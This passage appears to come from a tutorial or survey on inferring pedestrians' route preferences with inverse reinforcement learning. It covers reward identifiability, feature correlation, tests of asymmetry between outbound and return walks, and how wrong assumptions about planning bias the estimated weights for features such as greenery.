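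Their second theorem shows that the researcher can determine the reward up to an added constant if she observes people with the same reward but different discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets "sufficiently different" intuitively to mean that only trivial shaping can fit both environments at once.

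In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into one a computer can check. Each action in each state gives a linear equation relating the values in the two environments. With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknown values, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2n-1$. In one experiment, simulated people moved on a grid of 100 cells, and a random move replaced their chosen one 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The condition held, and the researchers recovered the reward up to a constant.

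Pedestrians rarely provide such a pair of environments, because a street leads to the same corner every time. Different discount factors could help in theory, but Oyama considers heavy discounting unlikely on ordinary networks. Oyama mentions an earlier study that did find short-sighted choices, among drivers in extreme congestion during a disaster. The researcher would also have to know how far ahead each group looks. In a toy problem with two simulated experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that every pair of assumed discount factors led to a unique reward, up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a unique reward can still be wrong.

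In an endless process, rewards can be inferred only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every reward changes no decision. On a street map, a walk ends at its destination and routes have different numbers of segments, so adding −1 to every segment's reward makes people prefer routes with fewer segments. That preference affects which routes they choose, which is how the taxi study could estimate its fixed penalty per road segment.

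#### Walks of a fixed length

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for conditions under which observing people in a single environment is enough to identify their reward. As Cao and colleagues describe the result, sufficiently long walks determine the reward up to a constant if everybody makes the same known number of choices, the reward doesn't change during the walk, and stopping in one place is worth no more than stopping in another. The map must also allow people to reach every state and must contain loops whose lengths have no common factor. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes and to any final reward that the researcher knows. In their example with three states and loops of two and three steps, seven choices are enough.

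Unlike a trip to the office, these walks can end anywhere. If someone walks her dog for exactly twenty streets and doesn't mind where she stops, a dislike of net climbing will show in her routes, because she will tend to finish downhill. If she must return home, every route has zero net climb, so the dislike won't show. If she gets a lift home from the bottom of the hill, the researcher must know what that lift is worth to her before attributing her tendency to finish downhill to a dislike of climbing.

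The condition on loops fails on a perfect grid of square blocks. If the corners are coloured black and white like a chessboard, every step changes colour. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching any black corner and subtracting 1 for any white one therefore changes a walk's total reward by an amount that depends only on where the walk starts and ends. A single diagonal path across a square removes this ambiguity because it creates a loop with an odd number of steps.

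Cao and colleagues use a similar condition for rewards that depend only on the state, not the action, a common restriction in machine learning. Whether this restriction helps identify pedestrians' rewards depends on how the modeller defines a state. If a state is a corner, a street's reward depends only on the corner at its end, and one diagonal path is enough to make the reward identifiable. If a state is a stretch of street in one direction, as in the taxi study, each direction can have its own reward. The restriction then doesn't limit the street rewards discussed above, so it doesn't rule out potential shaping.

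#### Rain, age and other things that no route changes

Rolland and colleagues also proved that observing any number of people in any number of environments will not identify the reward if it can be any function of state and action and the state includes a variable, such as rain, that changes regardless of what the person does. A pedestrian may hate rain, but if it falls equally on every route, it doesn't affect which one she takes. From her walks, we can learn only how rain changes the weights on other things, such as covered arcades. Likewise, a walker's age affects route choice in the model only if it changes the weight on something that differs between routes.

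Known features again make the reward easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, in which productivity varied independently of the firm's decisions. Their matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the enlarged matrix had rank 803, exactly what it needed, and they recovered all three weights with no additive constant left undetermined.

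A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the right behaviour in a new one. In a grid world with wind, observing people under four wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any new pattern, even though the reward remained unidentified.

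Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state, and to planners other than the soft-optimal one. Dependence on the next state makes no difference on an ordinary street, where the next corner is certain, but it matters at the level crossing from earlier. While the barrier is equally likely to be up or down, short-cut rewards of −4 (up) and −6 (down) have the same average as the original −2 and −8, so they predict the same choices. If the railway then keeps the barrier up 90% of the time, the original pair averages −2.6 and predicts that 80% of people will take the short cut instead of the safe way round, while the other pair averages −4.2 and predicts 45%.

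### Choosing one reward by rule

Since many rewards fit equally well, some researchers add a rule that selects one. Economists often fix the reward of one action, typically doing nothing, in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this to any rule that fixes an average of the rewards in each state, and proves that exactly one of the rewards related by shaping satisfies each such rule. Its method first estimates the choice probabilities, then solves a linear equation for that reward.

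A rule of this kind can give strange results on a street map. Suppose it requires the streets leaving each corner to have an average reward of zero. On the map where A and C share a first street, the original rewards are −1 for the shared street, −4 for B, and −3 and −2.5 for the rest of A and C. The rule changes these to +0.125, −0.125, −0.25 and +0.25, respectively. The new rewards predict the same walks, but people appear to enjoy the shared street, which is 100 m of bare pavement. Rawat and Rust call the economists' version of the assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong value leaves the fit perfect but may make predictions about a changed environment wrong.

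The 2025 paper also proves that any reward in the class is enough to compare two ways of behaving on the same streets. For example, the city could use any of them to work out how much better off people would be if they all followed the signs to C, because the potentials add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancel.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, select the simplest reward instead. They study rewards that can change over time, which are harder to identify because each state has a separate unknown reward at every step. One of their algorithms finds the reward that changes the fewest times. It works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and they prove that this greedy procedure gives the exact minimum. Another method looks for a reward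 that needs few features, without a list of candidate features, by solving an approximate version of the problem.

A reward that changes once would sensibly describe a pedestrian who strolls until she notices the time and then hurries. But if her hurry grew steadily from the first street, the rule would still favour a reward with fewer changes if one fitted, and the walks would provide no evidence against it. Preferring the simpler reward is an assumption about people, as is requiring a street to have the same reward in both directions.

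### Trees on wide streets

With a short list of symmetric features, potentials are no longer a problem, and the most common remaining difficulty is that features are correlated. Suppose that all the green streets in a city are wide and all the others are narrow. A weight of +0.5 per 100 m on green streets could then mean that walkers like trees and don't care about width, that they like width and don't care about trees, or that they like trees (+0.9) but dislike width (−0.4). All three combinations of weights predict the same walks on the existing streets.

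The rewards give different forecasts once the city plants trees along B, which is narrow. With weights of −1 on length and −0.5 on a crosswalk, B's share before planting is 27%. After planting, it is 63% if the weight on trees is +0.5, still 27% if people only like width, and 85% if the weight on trees is +0.9. Walks recorded before the planting can't help the planner choose between these forecasts, however many there are.

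In most cities the match is imperfect, so the weights are identifiable in principle but difficult to estimate. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the standard error of each weight is larger by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

than it would be if the features were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the researcher needs about five times as many walks for the same precision, and with 0.99 about fifty times as many. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their theorems, in which a matrix can have the required rank and still be so close to losing it that small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

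Whether the weights on trees and width can be separated depends on how the two features are correlated among routes that compete for the same trip. Even if wider streets tend to have more trees across the city as a whole, people's choices will separate the weights if many of them have to choose between a narrow green street and a wide bare one. A city with every combination of trees and width gives little help if the narrow green streets are all in a suburb where each trip has only one sensible route. A researcher planning a survey would therefore do better to look for trips that offer a choice between trees and width than to collect more walks in the same places.

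Leaving width out of the model makes the uncertainty harder to see. The greenery weight then includes any effect width has on the choices, and its standard error may be small because the model doesn't have to separate the two effects. In Yokohama, Oyama's greenery weight of +0.049 has a standard error of 0.010 in a model that leaves out width, traffic and shops.

Length and greenery are related in that study too, because Oyama measured greenery by the length of the green streets. Adding greenery to the capped model raised the standard error of the length weight from 0.007 to 0.020. But the standard error of the crosswalk weight also fell, from 0.171 to 0.068, which a correlation between features would not explain. The rise for length is therefore weak evidence of how much length and greenery overlap.

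## Do pedestrians choose routes the way the model supposes?

Researchers sometimes assume a rule like soft optimality because they have no recorded routes to test it on. Cerioli, Caselli and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Flux Analysis in a Confined University Campus Network*, estimated how busy each path is on a campus in Parma, Italy. Wi-Fi connections showed which buildings people had walked between, but not which paths they had taken. The researchers therefore assumed that a route's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length, and chose a rate that makes the shortest route about 28 times as likely as one 20% longer. Their data could not distinguish this ratio from a much smaller one, such as 2.

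Researchers who have recorded routes can run a better test of the model. Nobody knows pedestrians' true weights, but one prediction of soft optimality doesn't depend on them.

### The same streets there and back

Suppose that each street has the same reward in both directions. Someone walks from the station $o$ past corners $a$ and $b$ to the office $d$, and later goes back the same way. The two rewards are

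$$R_{\text{out}} = r_{oa} + r_{ab} + r_{bd}, \qquad R_{\text{home}} = r_{db} + r_{ba} + r_{ao} = R_{\text{out}} .$$

Every route to the office has a reverse with the same reward. If we leave out routes with loops, the partition function is therefore the same in both directions, and so is the probability of each route. With loops, the two partition functions can differ, because a walk ends as soon as it reaches its destination. A walker may pass the station twice on her way to the office, but she can't pass the office twice. The odds between any two loop-free routes still match:

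$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(1)}{P_{\text{out}}(2)} = e^{R_1 - R_2} = \frac{P_{\text{home}}(1)}{P_{\text{home}}(2)} .$$

If 27% of people take route A to the office, 27% take B and 45% take C, the same percentages should take those routes home. This prediction holds for any weights, and for features the researcher has never thought of. For example, a smell of drains on route A would affect people walking in either direction, so it could explain why they avoid the route but not why they avoid it only in the morning.

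If the penalty for climbing is proportional to height, the difference between a street's uphill and downhill rewards doesn't affect the choice of route either, because it is only potential shaping. Even people who hate going up far more than they like coming down should then choose the same streets in both directions.

Steepness can make people's route choices differ between the two directions of a trip. Suppose an office is 30 m above a station, and two equally long routes connect them, one up a gentle slope and one up a steep flight of steps. Each metre of climbing lowers a route's reward by 0.05 on the slope and 0.10 on the steps, while descending has no effect on either. On the way up, the slope's reward is 1.5 higher, so 82% of people take it. On the way down, the rewards are equal and 50% take it. These walkers are soft-optimal, and a model with the right features would predict their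 choices in both directions.

There are other good reasons to vary the route. A park that is pleasant at eight in the morning may be dark at six in the evening. Random noise that decreases towards the destination, as in one of Oyama's Yokohama models, can also give overlapping routes different shares in the two directions. Asymmetry would therefore be evidence against the basic model, but it would not by itself show that anyone had planned badly.

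### Half a million walks

Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, obtained 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco from a company whose smartphone app had tracked its users for a year. They dropped straight-line walks, which involve no interesting choice, and trips whose shortest route was under 200 m. They also dropped walks more than 80% longer than the shortest route, to exclude sightseeing, exercise and trips with several purposes. That left 354,720 walks, averaging about 860 m.

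People's routes were longer than the shortest ones, and the gap grew with the distance between origin and destination, even as a proportion of the trip. Most of this growth occurred at distances under a kilometre. The researchers suggest that the gap grows because longer routes are harder to evaluate. However, soft optimality also predicts longer detours on longer trips. In the model, an extra 100 m deters people equally on a short trip and a long one, but a long trip offers many more routes that are 100 m longer than the shortest.

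Comparing walks in opposite directions is a more direct test. It requires many walks between the same two points, so Bongiorno and colleagues used parts of walks as well as whole ones. They looked for pairs of points 200 to 250 m apart with at least 50 recorded walks between them, including at least 20 in each direction.

Their test treats each walk as a random draw. Suppose someone has walked 20 times in each direction, taking route A 12 times and route B 8 times on the way out, and A 8 times and B 12 times on the way back. Pooling the 40 walks gives each route a share of one half. If direction doesn't matter, a difference at least this large will occur by chance about one time in five, so it is no evidence of asymmetry. If the counts are 15 and 5 on the way out and 5 and 15 on the way back, the probability is only about 1 in 800.

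The researchers first tested each person's walks separately. In Boston, using walks by 101 people, they could reject symmetry at the 5% significance level for 32% of 316 pairs of points. In San Francisco, using walks by 73 people, they could reject it for 24% of 235 pairs. Chance alone would lead to rejection for about 5% of pairs. They then combined walks by different people, which gave them 3,000 pairs in Boston and 2,865 in San Francisco, and again found significant asymmetry.

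These percentages don't measure how often people change their route. With only 20 walks in one direction, the test will miss many modest differences. A single long walk can also count towards several pairs, so the 316 pairs provide less evidence than 316 separate experiments would.

Malleson, Vanky and colleagues (2018), in *The characteristics of asymmetric pedestrian behavior*, had earlier tried to measure asymmetry in greater Boston. They divided the area into a grid and compared how many of 84,955 walks crossed each boundary between cells in each direction. The flows differed by 15%, which they interpret as people changing their route 15% of the time. But the figure is hard to interpret. Each cell is about 850 m across, so a walker could take a different street home without affecting the figure. Someone who walks to work and takes the bus home adds to the asymmetry without changing her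 walking route. Opposite imbalances can also cancel when walks are counted together. When Malleson and colleagues split the walks by length, the asymmetry was 16% for the longer half and 18% for the shorter half, both above the 15% for all walks.

### Heading towards the destination

To explain the asymmetry, Bongiorno and colleagues propose that people prefer streets that point towards their destination. The cost of a street in their model is its length multiplied by the angle between the street and the straight line to the destination, and the cost of a route is

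$$C = \sum_i |\theta_i|\, l_i ,$$

with angles in radians. A 100 m street that leads straight towards the destination costs nothing. One at right angles to that line costs 157.

This cost can differ between a route and its reverse. Suppose the office is 400 m north and 300 m east of the station, and a walker can go north and then east or east and then north, along one unbroken street each time. Both routes are 700 m long. If we measure the angle in radians at the start of each street, going north first has a cost of 0.643 × 400 = 257, and the street east then adds nothing because it points straight at the office. Going east first has a cost of 0.927 × 300 = 278. The walker therefore starts with the longer street. Starting with the longer street also has the lower cost on the way home, so she goes south first and returns by the other route.

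The prediction depends on how the map divides the streets. If side streets cut both routes into 100 m blocks and we measure the angle again at every corner, the costs become 366 for going north first and 336 for going east first. The walker now starts with the shorter street in each direction. Her two routes still differ, but each is now the one she previously took in the opposite direction.

One pedestrian in the data took a 938 m route although a 935 m route was available. The angle cost was 400 for the chosen route and 516 for the shorter one. Google Maps listed both as 950 m, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing between them by length.

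The researchers compared the angle model with one in which people minimise distance but misjudge the length of each street at random. Each model has one adjustable number, the size of its random error. For each walk, they ran both models 1,000 times and counted how often each produced the exact route the person took. The angle model gave that route a higher probability than the distance model did for 68% of walks between points 150 m apart, but for only 53% at 1 km.

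They suggest that people rely on direction for short trips and pay more attention to distance on long ones, where a poor choice takes more effort. The fall from 68% to 53% might also be due partly to the method. On a long walk with many possible routes, neither model will often predict the exact route taken, so the comparison becomes noisier. The short trips are also unusual, because a walk between points 150 m apart stayed in the data only if the streets made its shortest route at least 200 m, a third longer than the straight line.

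Minimising noisy distance is also a much weaker rival to the angle model than a fitted maximum-entropy model with many features would be. It leaves out crosswalks, turns and greenery. In Boston, its typical fitted error makes a street seem nearly three times as long as it is, or only about a third as long. People do not misjudge streets that badly, so the error was presumably standing in for everything else they care about. A model that included the missing features might have beaten the angle model.

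The asymmetry is therefore better evidence against the basic maximum-entropy model than the 68%. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* proves that noisy distance minimisation must be symmetric, and the derivation above extends this prediction to any soft-optimal model in which streets have the same reward both ways and the noise is constant. Adding more features that have the same value in both directions can't produce asymmetry.

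### Choosing routes on maps

Psychologists had found similar asymmetries in the laboratory. *The initial segment strategy* (Bailenson, Shum and Uttal, 2000) proposed that people judge a route mostly by how straight its beginning is. In one experiment, 23 students chose between two routes that were identical except that one was upside down, so one began straight and ended with bends, and the other began with bends and ended straight. The students chose the route with the straight start 64% of the time. When the researchers swapped the origin and destination, the students tended to switch routes.

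Another experiment tested whether this is a preference or a way to save effort. Each map had a shortest route and two others that were 50% longer, one with a straight start and one with a winding start. The researchers showed the maps to 60 students, either for three quarters of a second or for as long as they wanted, and told half of them to find the shortest route.

| Viewing time and instruction | Straight start | Winding start | Shortest |
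|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, no instruction | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Unlimited, no instruction | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Brief, told to find the shortest | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Unlimited, told to find the shortest | 11% | 1% | 88% |

A short viewing time would make anyone's choices noisier, but noise alone should raise the shares of the two longer routes equally. Among students given no instruction, the route with the straight start led the other by 15 percentage points when viewing time was short, and this lead disappeared when they had time to look. A stable preference for straight starts should not depend on viewing time. Bailenson and colleagues conclude that favoring a straight start is a rule of thumb people can set aside. The last row, where the straight start led by 11% to 1%, does not fit this pattern well.

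The effect also appeared on real campus maps. On one map, one route was about a fifth longer than its main alternative. The students chose the longer route 41% of the time when it began straight, but only 12% of the time for the same trip in reverse.

People also seem to prefer routes that go south. Brunyé, Collier and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Selecting Routes through Real-World Environments*, asked 100 people to choose between equally long routes drawn on satellite images. Flat ground and a straight start influenced their choices strongly, and a southern direction did so more weakly. One explanation is that people associate north with uphill. According to Science News' *Travelers have southern bias*, the preference appeared only when people imagined the trip from ground level, not from above. Deslauriers and Holmes, in *The role of regional topography in route planning*, found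 that residents of Colorado Springs, which has mountains to the west, preferred eastern routes to western ones of the same length.

A preference for southern routes would often pass the there-and-back test. Between two places on an east–west line, the route that bends south is the southern one in both directions, so a walker with this preference will take it both ways. The method would attribute her choices to whatever features the southern streets happen to have. Taking the same route both ways therefore doesn't prove that people plan as the model assumes.

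*The principles of pedestrian route choice* (Tong and Bode, 2022), a review, compares two broad theories. One is utility theory, which includes soft optimality. The other is that people rely on simple rules, such as taking the street closest to the direction of the destination, minimising the number of decisions or continuing in the same direction. The review concludes that the precise process is unknown and varies with the situation.

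#### Where the streets disagree with the laboratory

If pedestrians preferred long straight starts, the first segments of their routes should be longer than those of the shortest routes. Bongiorno and colleagues found that the first segments were consistently shorter, and doubt that this rule causes the asymmetry. But the start and end of each walk were hidden for privacy, and the researchers trimmed both ends, within about 100 m, so the first segment they measured was often not the first one the person walked. The students also chose from maps that showed every bend at once, whereas a pedestrian at a street corner can't see them all.

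Montello, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *The symmetry and asymmetry of pedestrian route choice*, studied walking in a real setting with some of the control of a laboratory. They had 52 students walk between named places on their campus in California, without telling them that they would later repeat two of the trips in reverse. The researchers measured how far apart two people's routes were when they walked in the same direction and when they walked in opposite directions. If direction doesn't affect route choice, the two distances should be equal.

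On the scale used by Montello and colleagues, routes between places 276 m apart differed by 23.4% in opposite directions and 20.0% in the same direction, a statistically significant gap. For places 562 m apart, the figures were 18.3% and 18.0%, and the gap was just short of significance. Students who varied their route between one pair of places were no more likely to do so between the other pair. Montello and colleagues think it unlikely that a single rule shared by everybody caused the asymmetry.

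However, all the students made the trips in the same order, and their routes became more direct as the experiment went on, probably because they were getting tired. For the closer pair, the outward trip was the first of the experiment and averaged 335 m, while the return was the fifth and averaged 314 m. Some of the asymmetry on that pair may therefore reflect the order of the trips, which the experiment can't separate from their direction.

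### Explanations that spare the model

Unmeasured qualities of the streets can explain much of the general preference for routes that aren't the shortest. *An Example of Complex Pedestrian Route Choice* describes football fans in Karlsruhe, Germany, walking from the market place to the stadium through a castle garden. The western route through the garden is 895 m and the eastern one 926 m, yet almost everyone takes the eastern one. If length were all that mattered, only about 28% would choose the longer route, based on Oyama's length weight from Yokohama. But the eastern route is paved, while the western one crosses a meadow that gets muddy after rain. The fans may also misjudge the lengths, follow the crowd or keep to a route they know.

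Hardly any fans take the shorter route, either to the stadium or back to the market place. They may set off eastward because the stadium lies in that direction, but that wouldn't explain their route back. The paving explains their choices in both directions at least as well as the angle model does.

**Habit** is a more serious problem for the test on individuals. Suppose two routes are equally good, and a newcomer picks one at random on her first walk to work and one at random on her first walk home, then repeats those choices every day. Half of such people will take different routes to and from work, and after 20 walks each way they will fail the test decisively, even though the only decisions they made were soft-optimal. *Understanding Differences in Wayfinding Strategies*, by Hegarty, He and colleagues, distinguishes people who follow familiar routes from those who work out new ones, so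 a group will probably contain both.

People can also become committed to a route during a single walk. Tong and Bode's *Higher investment levels into pre-planned routes increase the adherence of pedestrians* examines whether people stick to a planned route more firmly the further they have walked along it. Such commitment would depart in a different way from the basic model, in which only the walker's present position affects what she does next.

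Bongiorno and colleagues anticipated the problem of memorised routes, so they also combined walks by different people. If each person picks a habitual route at random, these choices should average out across a crowd. How well they average out depends on how many people walked between each pair of points, but the study required only 50 walks per pair, which fewer than 50 people could have made.

#### When tastes differ

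Combining data from people with different preferences can also mislead. Suppose two routes are equally long, but one has a 100 m green stretch. Half the walkers like trees, with a weight of +2 per 100 m, and the other half dislike walking under them, with a weight of −1. Then 88% of the first group and 27% of the second take the green route, which is 57% of all walkers. A model with one shared weight fits this overall share perfectly with +0.30, which describes neither group.

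The shared weight also predicts badly. If the city extends the greenery to 300 m, almost all the tree-lovers but only 5% of the others will take the green route, or 52% of walkers overall. The model predicts 71%. Someone looking only at the shared weight of +0.30 would think that walkers like trees mildly and that more trees would attract more walkers.

Mixed tastes don't create asymmetry if the same people walk both ways. But suppose tree-lovers make up 80% of the people walking out and only 20% of those walking back, perhaps because many take the bus home. The green route's share is 76% on the way out and 39% on the way back, although nobody's preferences depend on direction. The test on combined walks could detect this as asymmetry, but the test on individuals could not, because it compares each person only with herself.

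So habit could explain the individual results, and mixed tastes could explain the combined results. Neither easily explains both, but together they might. The campus experiment is useful here because the same people walked in both directions and had no established routine for most of the trips, although the order of the walks is another possible cause.

#### Apps, errands and GPS

Some pedestrians may not have chosen their route but followed a phone app, in which case the route reflects the app's priorities. *Route choice to inform navigation system design and accessibility analysis (2025)*, a review of studies on older pedestrians, notes that routing systems rarely take these people's preferences or constraints into account. A researcher who fits weights to routes from such an app could wrongly conclude that older people don't mind steps. In Boston and San Francisco, most recorded routes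 differed substantially from Google's suggestions, so apps probably weren't the main influence there. Apps are also an unlikely cause of the asymmetry between outbound and return routes, since an app that simply minimises distance would normally send people home by the same streets.

Errands are a better candidate. Malleson and colleagues suggest that people may go shopping on the way home from work but not on the way there. Bongiorno and colleagues treated a walk as finished only after a pause of more than five minutes, so a three-minute stop at a bakery would leave a single walk with an unexplained detour. A longer stop splits the trip in two, but the second destination can still affect the first route. The Psychonomic Society's *Stepping right when your next destination is straight ahead* describes research by Fu, Bravo and Roskos on this effect. Someone going to the bakery and then to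 the gym may favour streets on the gym's side. The model treats the bakery as her only destination, so her choice of those streets looks like a preference for something on them.

The app recorded a position every 15 seconds on average, accurate to within 10 m. At an ordinary walking pace, that is a point about every 20 m, which is enough to follow someone along a street but not always enough to distinguish two parallel paths. Maps are sometimes incomplete. Malleson and colleagues show a walk through a shopping centre and car park that had no paths on the map, so the software assigned the walk to streets the person had not used. Random errors should affect both directions alike and would mostly hide an asymmetry. Errors would create one only if they depended on direction, for example if a phone's position were less accurate just after its owner left a building.

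These explanations probably account for part of the asymmetry, but no one has measured how much. People also don't seem to simply choose the shortest route with occasional mistakes, even when that is their stated aim. In the experiments in *Wayfinding in pairs*, researchers asked people to plan routes that minimised both time and distance, but the shortest routes were not the most popular. Other features, such as the number of turns and whether a street sign marked them, may have made some routes seem easier to follow.

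### Can a direction feature rescue the model?

A researcher can reply that the model was only missing a feature, and add the angle penalty to the reward with its own weight. The reward for walking along a street then depends on the destination, but this causes little difficulty because the backward pass already runs separately for each destination. The reward is no longer the same in both directions, so the model can predict asymmetric routes.

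With a weight of −1 per 100 m of length, the 938 m route in the Bongiorno example gets a 49% share against the 935 m one. Adding the angle feature, with an illustrative weight of −1 per 100 units of angle cost, raises that share to 76%. On a large set of walks, the extra feature would very likely improve the fit, and it might also improve predictions for people whose walks were not used to fit the model.

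But the weight could describe two different people. One likes to head towards her destination, perhaps because she worries about getting lost, and would happily walk further to do so. Another wants only a short walk and uses direction to guess which route is shorter. If both choose the same streets, the method gives them the same weight. More walks of the same kind would not separate them, because they differ in how they turn what they want into choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

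Although the formula for the angle cost looks like a simple rule, it does not settle the question, because finding the route with the lowest total means comparing whole routes, just as finding the shortest one does. Tong and Bode's review describes a rule that would save effort, which is to take the street at each corner that points most nearly towards the destination. The rule and the formula can lead to very different routes. Someone following the rule will be drawn to a street that heads straight for the office, even if it ends at a railway line they don't know about. A model that adds the angle cost along whole routes will predict that hardly anyone takes that street, because nobody can reach the office that way without turning back.

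The distinction matters when the city tries to help pedestrians. Suppose it opens a path that saves 80 m but starts off in the wrong direction, adding 100 units of angle cost. With the weights above, the path's reward is 0.2 lower than the old route's, so 45% of people will use it. The city then puts up a sign that reads "80 m shorter". Walkers who were using direction to guess the distance no longer need to. If their length weight stays the same, the path's reward is now 0.8 higher than the old route's, and 69% of them will take it. Walkers who like heading towards their destination for its own sake already had good reason to avoid the path, and the sign should change little for them.

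Such a sign would do roughly what the longer viewing time did in the laboratory, where the preference for a straight start mostly disappeared once people could compare the routes properly. The result would still need careful interpretation, because people can also take a sign to mean that a path is safe, or simply learn from it that the path exists. To separate those effects, the city could put signs with only the destination's name on some paths and signs that also give the distance on others.

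## How far off is the recovered reward when walkers plan differently?

Suppose two equally long routes connect the station and the office, and one of them has a 100 m green stretch. The walkers prefer routes that start in the direction of their destination, as Bongiorno and colleagues' data suggest many people do, and don't care about greenery. The green route starts in the direction of the office, so 80% of people take it on the way there. On the way back, the other route starts in the direction of the station, so only 20% take the green one.

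A researcher who has recorded only the outward walks, and who assumes soft optimality, will find a greenery weight of

$$\theta_G = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

when the true weight is zero. If 100 m of walking counts as −1, these walkers seem willing to go 139 m out of their way for 100 m of trees. The model predicts further outward walks perfectly. But if the city plants trees along the other route too, the model predicts that the first route's share will fall to 50%, and it will stay at 80%. The return walks alone would give a weight of −1.39, as if people avoided trees.

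With equal numbers of walks in each direction, half of all walks use the green route and the estimated weight is zero. This happens to be the right reward, so the researcher will correctly predict that planting trees changes nothing. But the model predicts a 50% share for the green route in each direction, and both predictions are wrong by 30 percentage points.

Recovering the correct weight of zero depends on the balance of outward and return walks in the sample. If three quarters of the recorded walks are outward, the green route's overall share is 65% and the estimated weight is 0.62. With 10,000 walks, the standard error would be about 0.02. More data with the same balance would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

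*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that misjudging the amount of noise only rescales the reward. This error does less damage, because rescaling cannot turn a true weight of zero into 1.39.

In this example, the researcher could recover the true $\theta_G$ by adding a term $\delta$ for starting in the right direction. The outward walks give $\theta_G + \delta = 1.39$ and the return walks give $\theta_G - \delta = -1.39$, so $\theta_G$ is zero and $\delta$ is 1.39. But she would have to think of adding the term, and assume that direction matters equally on outward and return walks.

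### Trees that people notice only at the corner

Oyama measured a similar error for a different planner. In *Global path preference and local response*, travellers know what Oyama calls global features, such as street lengths, across the whole network before they set out. They notice local features, such as greenery, only when they reach a corner where a street with that feature begins.

Write $g_{ij}$ for the reward that the global features give the street from $i$ to $j$, and $\ell_{ij}$ for the reward from the local ones. In the simplest version, with one noise scale throughout, the model is

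$$V(i) = \log\sum_j e^{\,g_{ij}+V(j)}, \qquad P(j\mid i) = \frac{e^{\,g_{ij}+\ell_{ij}+V(j)}}{\sum_m e^{\,g_{im}+\ell_{im}+V(m)}} .$$

The local reward affects the choice at the corner but is missing from $V$, so trees further along don't attract walkers yet. If no feature is local, the model is the standard one.

This example uses the map on which routes A and C share their first street and divide at corner $k$, with the earlier weights of −1 on length, −0.5 on a crosswalk and +0.5 on greenery. When everybody knew about the trees in advance, 73% of people set off along the shared street and 45% ended up on C. If people instead discover the trees only at $k$, where the whole green stretch comes into view, 58% set off along the shared street, because from the station, C looks like a long walk without trees. Of those who reach $k$, 62% turn onto C, as before. The final shares are 22% for A,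 42% for B and 36% for C.

If a researcher fits the standard model to these shares, keeping the weights on length and crosswalks fixed, the greenery weight comes out at +0.37 instead of +0.5. The model assumes that the trees were already attracting people at the station. Fewer people came than a weight of +0.5 would imply, so the fit lowers the weight, as if people liked trees less.

The error is worse if the green stretch starts one corner beyond $k$ and is the only way on from that corner. By the time walkers see the trees, they have already made their choice. C's share is then 16%, the same as it would be with no trees, so the standard model gives a greenery weight of zero even though these people like trees as much as before.

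Oyama tested both models on simulated travellers in the Sioux Falls road network. The feature was road capacity, measured relative to the largest in the network and multiplied by the road's length. One group of travellers knew the capacities in advance and gave them a weight of 0.5. Another group noticed them only at each junction and gave them a weight of 2.0. Everyone gave length a weight of −2.5. Each group made 24,000 trips, which Oyama split into ten samples. The table gives the average estimates.

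| Travellers | Fitted model | Length | Capacity, known in advance | Capacity, noticed at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know capacity in advance (true weight 0.5) | Global | −2.49 | 0.51 | – |
| | Local | −1.87 | – | 0.10 |
| | Both terms | −2.50 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Notice it at the junction (true weight 2.0) | Global | −2.72 | 0.78 | – |
| | Local | −2.47 | – | 1.97 |
| | Both terms | −2.48 | 0.03 | 1.94 |

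The standard model estimates a true weight of 2.0 as 0.78, with a standard error of only 0.08. The opposite mistake gives an estimate of 0.10 for a true weight of 0.5. These errors also change the ratios. For travellers who notice capacity at the junction, the largest roads should seem 80% shorter than they are, but the standard model's estimates imply 29%.

The model with both terms recovers the true reward for either group, but both groups planned in ways that the model allows for. The result doesn't show what the model would infer from travellers who simply prefer streets pointing towards their destination.

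### Greenery in Yokohama

Oyama then applied the models to the 410 walks around Kannai station. This time, a program measured greenery from Google Street View images as the share of a street's view that plants take up. The models also included sidewalk width. In the table, the $t$ value is the estimate divided by its standard error. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives all 410 walks together, so a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

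| How walkers perceive greenery | Greenery weight | $t$ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.072 | 1.26 | −1,701.2 |
| At the corner | 0.139 | 3.04 | −1,697.3 |
| Both: in advance | 0.019 | 0.28 | −1,697.3 |
| Both: at the corner | 0.132 | 2.42 | (same model) |
| At the corner, with a separate noise scale for the rest of the route | 0.096 | 2.18 | −1,689.6 |

A researcher using the standard model would report no clear evidence that greenery affects where people walk. With the same data, treating greenery as local nearly doubles its weight and makes it statistically significant.

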